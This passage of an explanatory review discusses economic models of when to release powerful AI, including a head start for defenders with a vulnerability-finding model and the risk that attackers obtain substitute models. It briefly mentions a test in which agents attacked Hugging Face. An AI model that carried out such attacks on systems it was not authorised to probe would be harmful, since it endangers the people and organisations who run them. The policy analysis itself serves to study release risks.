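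Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which would lower the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release, from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic restricted the model to selected users, and Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

The 24 weeks is an estimate, not a measured result. Landolt and colleagues asked five simulated experts, all running on the language model GPT-5.1, to estimate the weekly chances from test results. They also chose the cost of delay, and a higher cost shortens the head start.

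A more basic weakness of their model is its assumption that attackers can't get a similar AI from anyone else during the head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops this assumption. Well-funded attackers may steal a model or use a foreign one, while volunteers who maintain important software often can't. Restricting a model may therefore delay many defenders more than it delays the most dangerous attackers. In Commey's illustrative case, attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43.

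A head start works only if the chosen defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before public release. With Commey's figure for attackers and a 24-week head start, defenders who take three months on average would succeed about 73 percent of the time, compared with only about 30 percent for those who take a year. Helping defenders install repairs faster may therefore be more useful than extending the head start. Free access would also help less skilled attackers, and nobody could recall the copies, so Commey does not conclude that developers should publish their models.

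### What the models leave out

Most of these models have a single decision-maker or a regulator that everyone obeys. Gan represents a foreign rival only as a fixed deadline, although a real rival might speed up, slow down or agree to a common limit. The calculated speeds are therefore more useful for setting a shared rule than for deciding what one company should do alone. Gan also assumes that assessors can measure the danger, and concedes that regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes AI models more capable.

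AI also changes faster than some economic models assume. Acemoglu and Lensman treat each year without a disaster as evidence about the same technology, but companies replace their AI models every few months, and a good safety record for one may be weak evidence about the next. In Gan's analysis, if half of all safety knowledge went out of date as AI models improved, the 12-month plan would work only with more productive safety research than Gan assumes.

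The calculations mostly add up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Hugging Face gained nothing from the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked it. Several of the models also treat a 1 percent chance of losing 100 units as no worse than a certain loss of one unit. That may be reasonable for money, but many people would reject it when the possible loss is human extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that allowing for risk aversion could greatly change the answer.

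Finally, in the simpler models, decision-makers act as soon as they learn of a danger. In practice, withdrawal can take years, as it did with the drug Makena. In the example of a technology that might do harm worth 10B a year, immediate release was right because people would withdraw it after one year. If they took ten years, the loss would reach 100B, and waiting would have been better.
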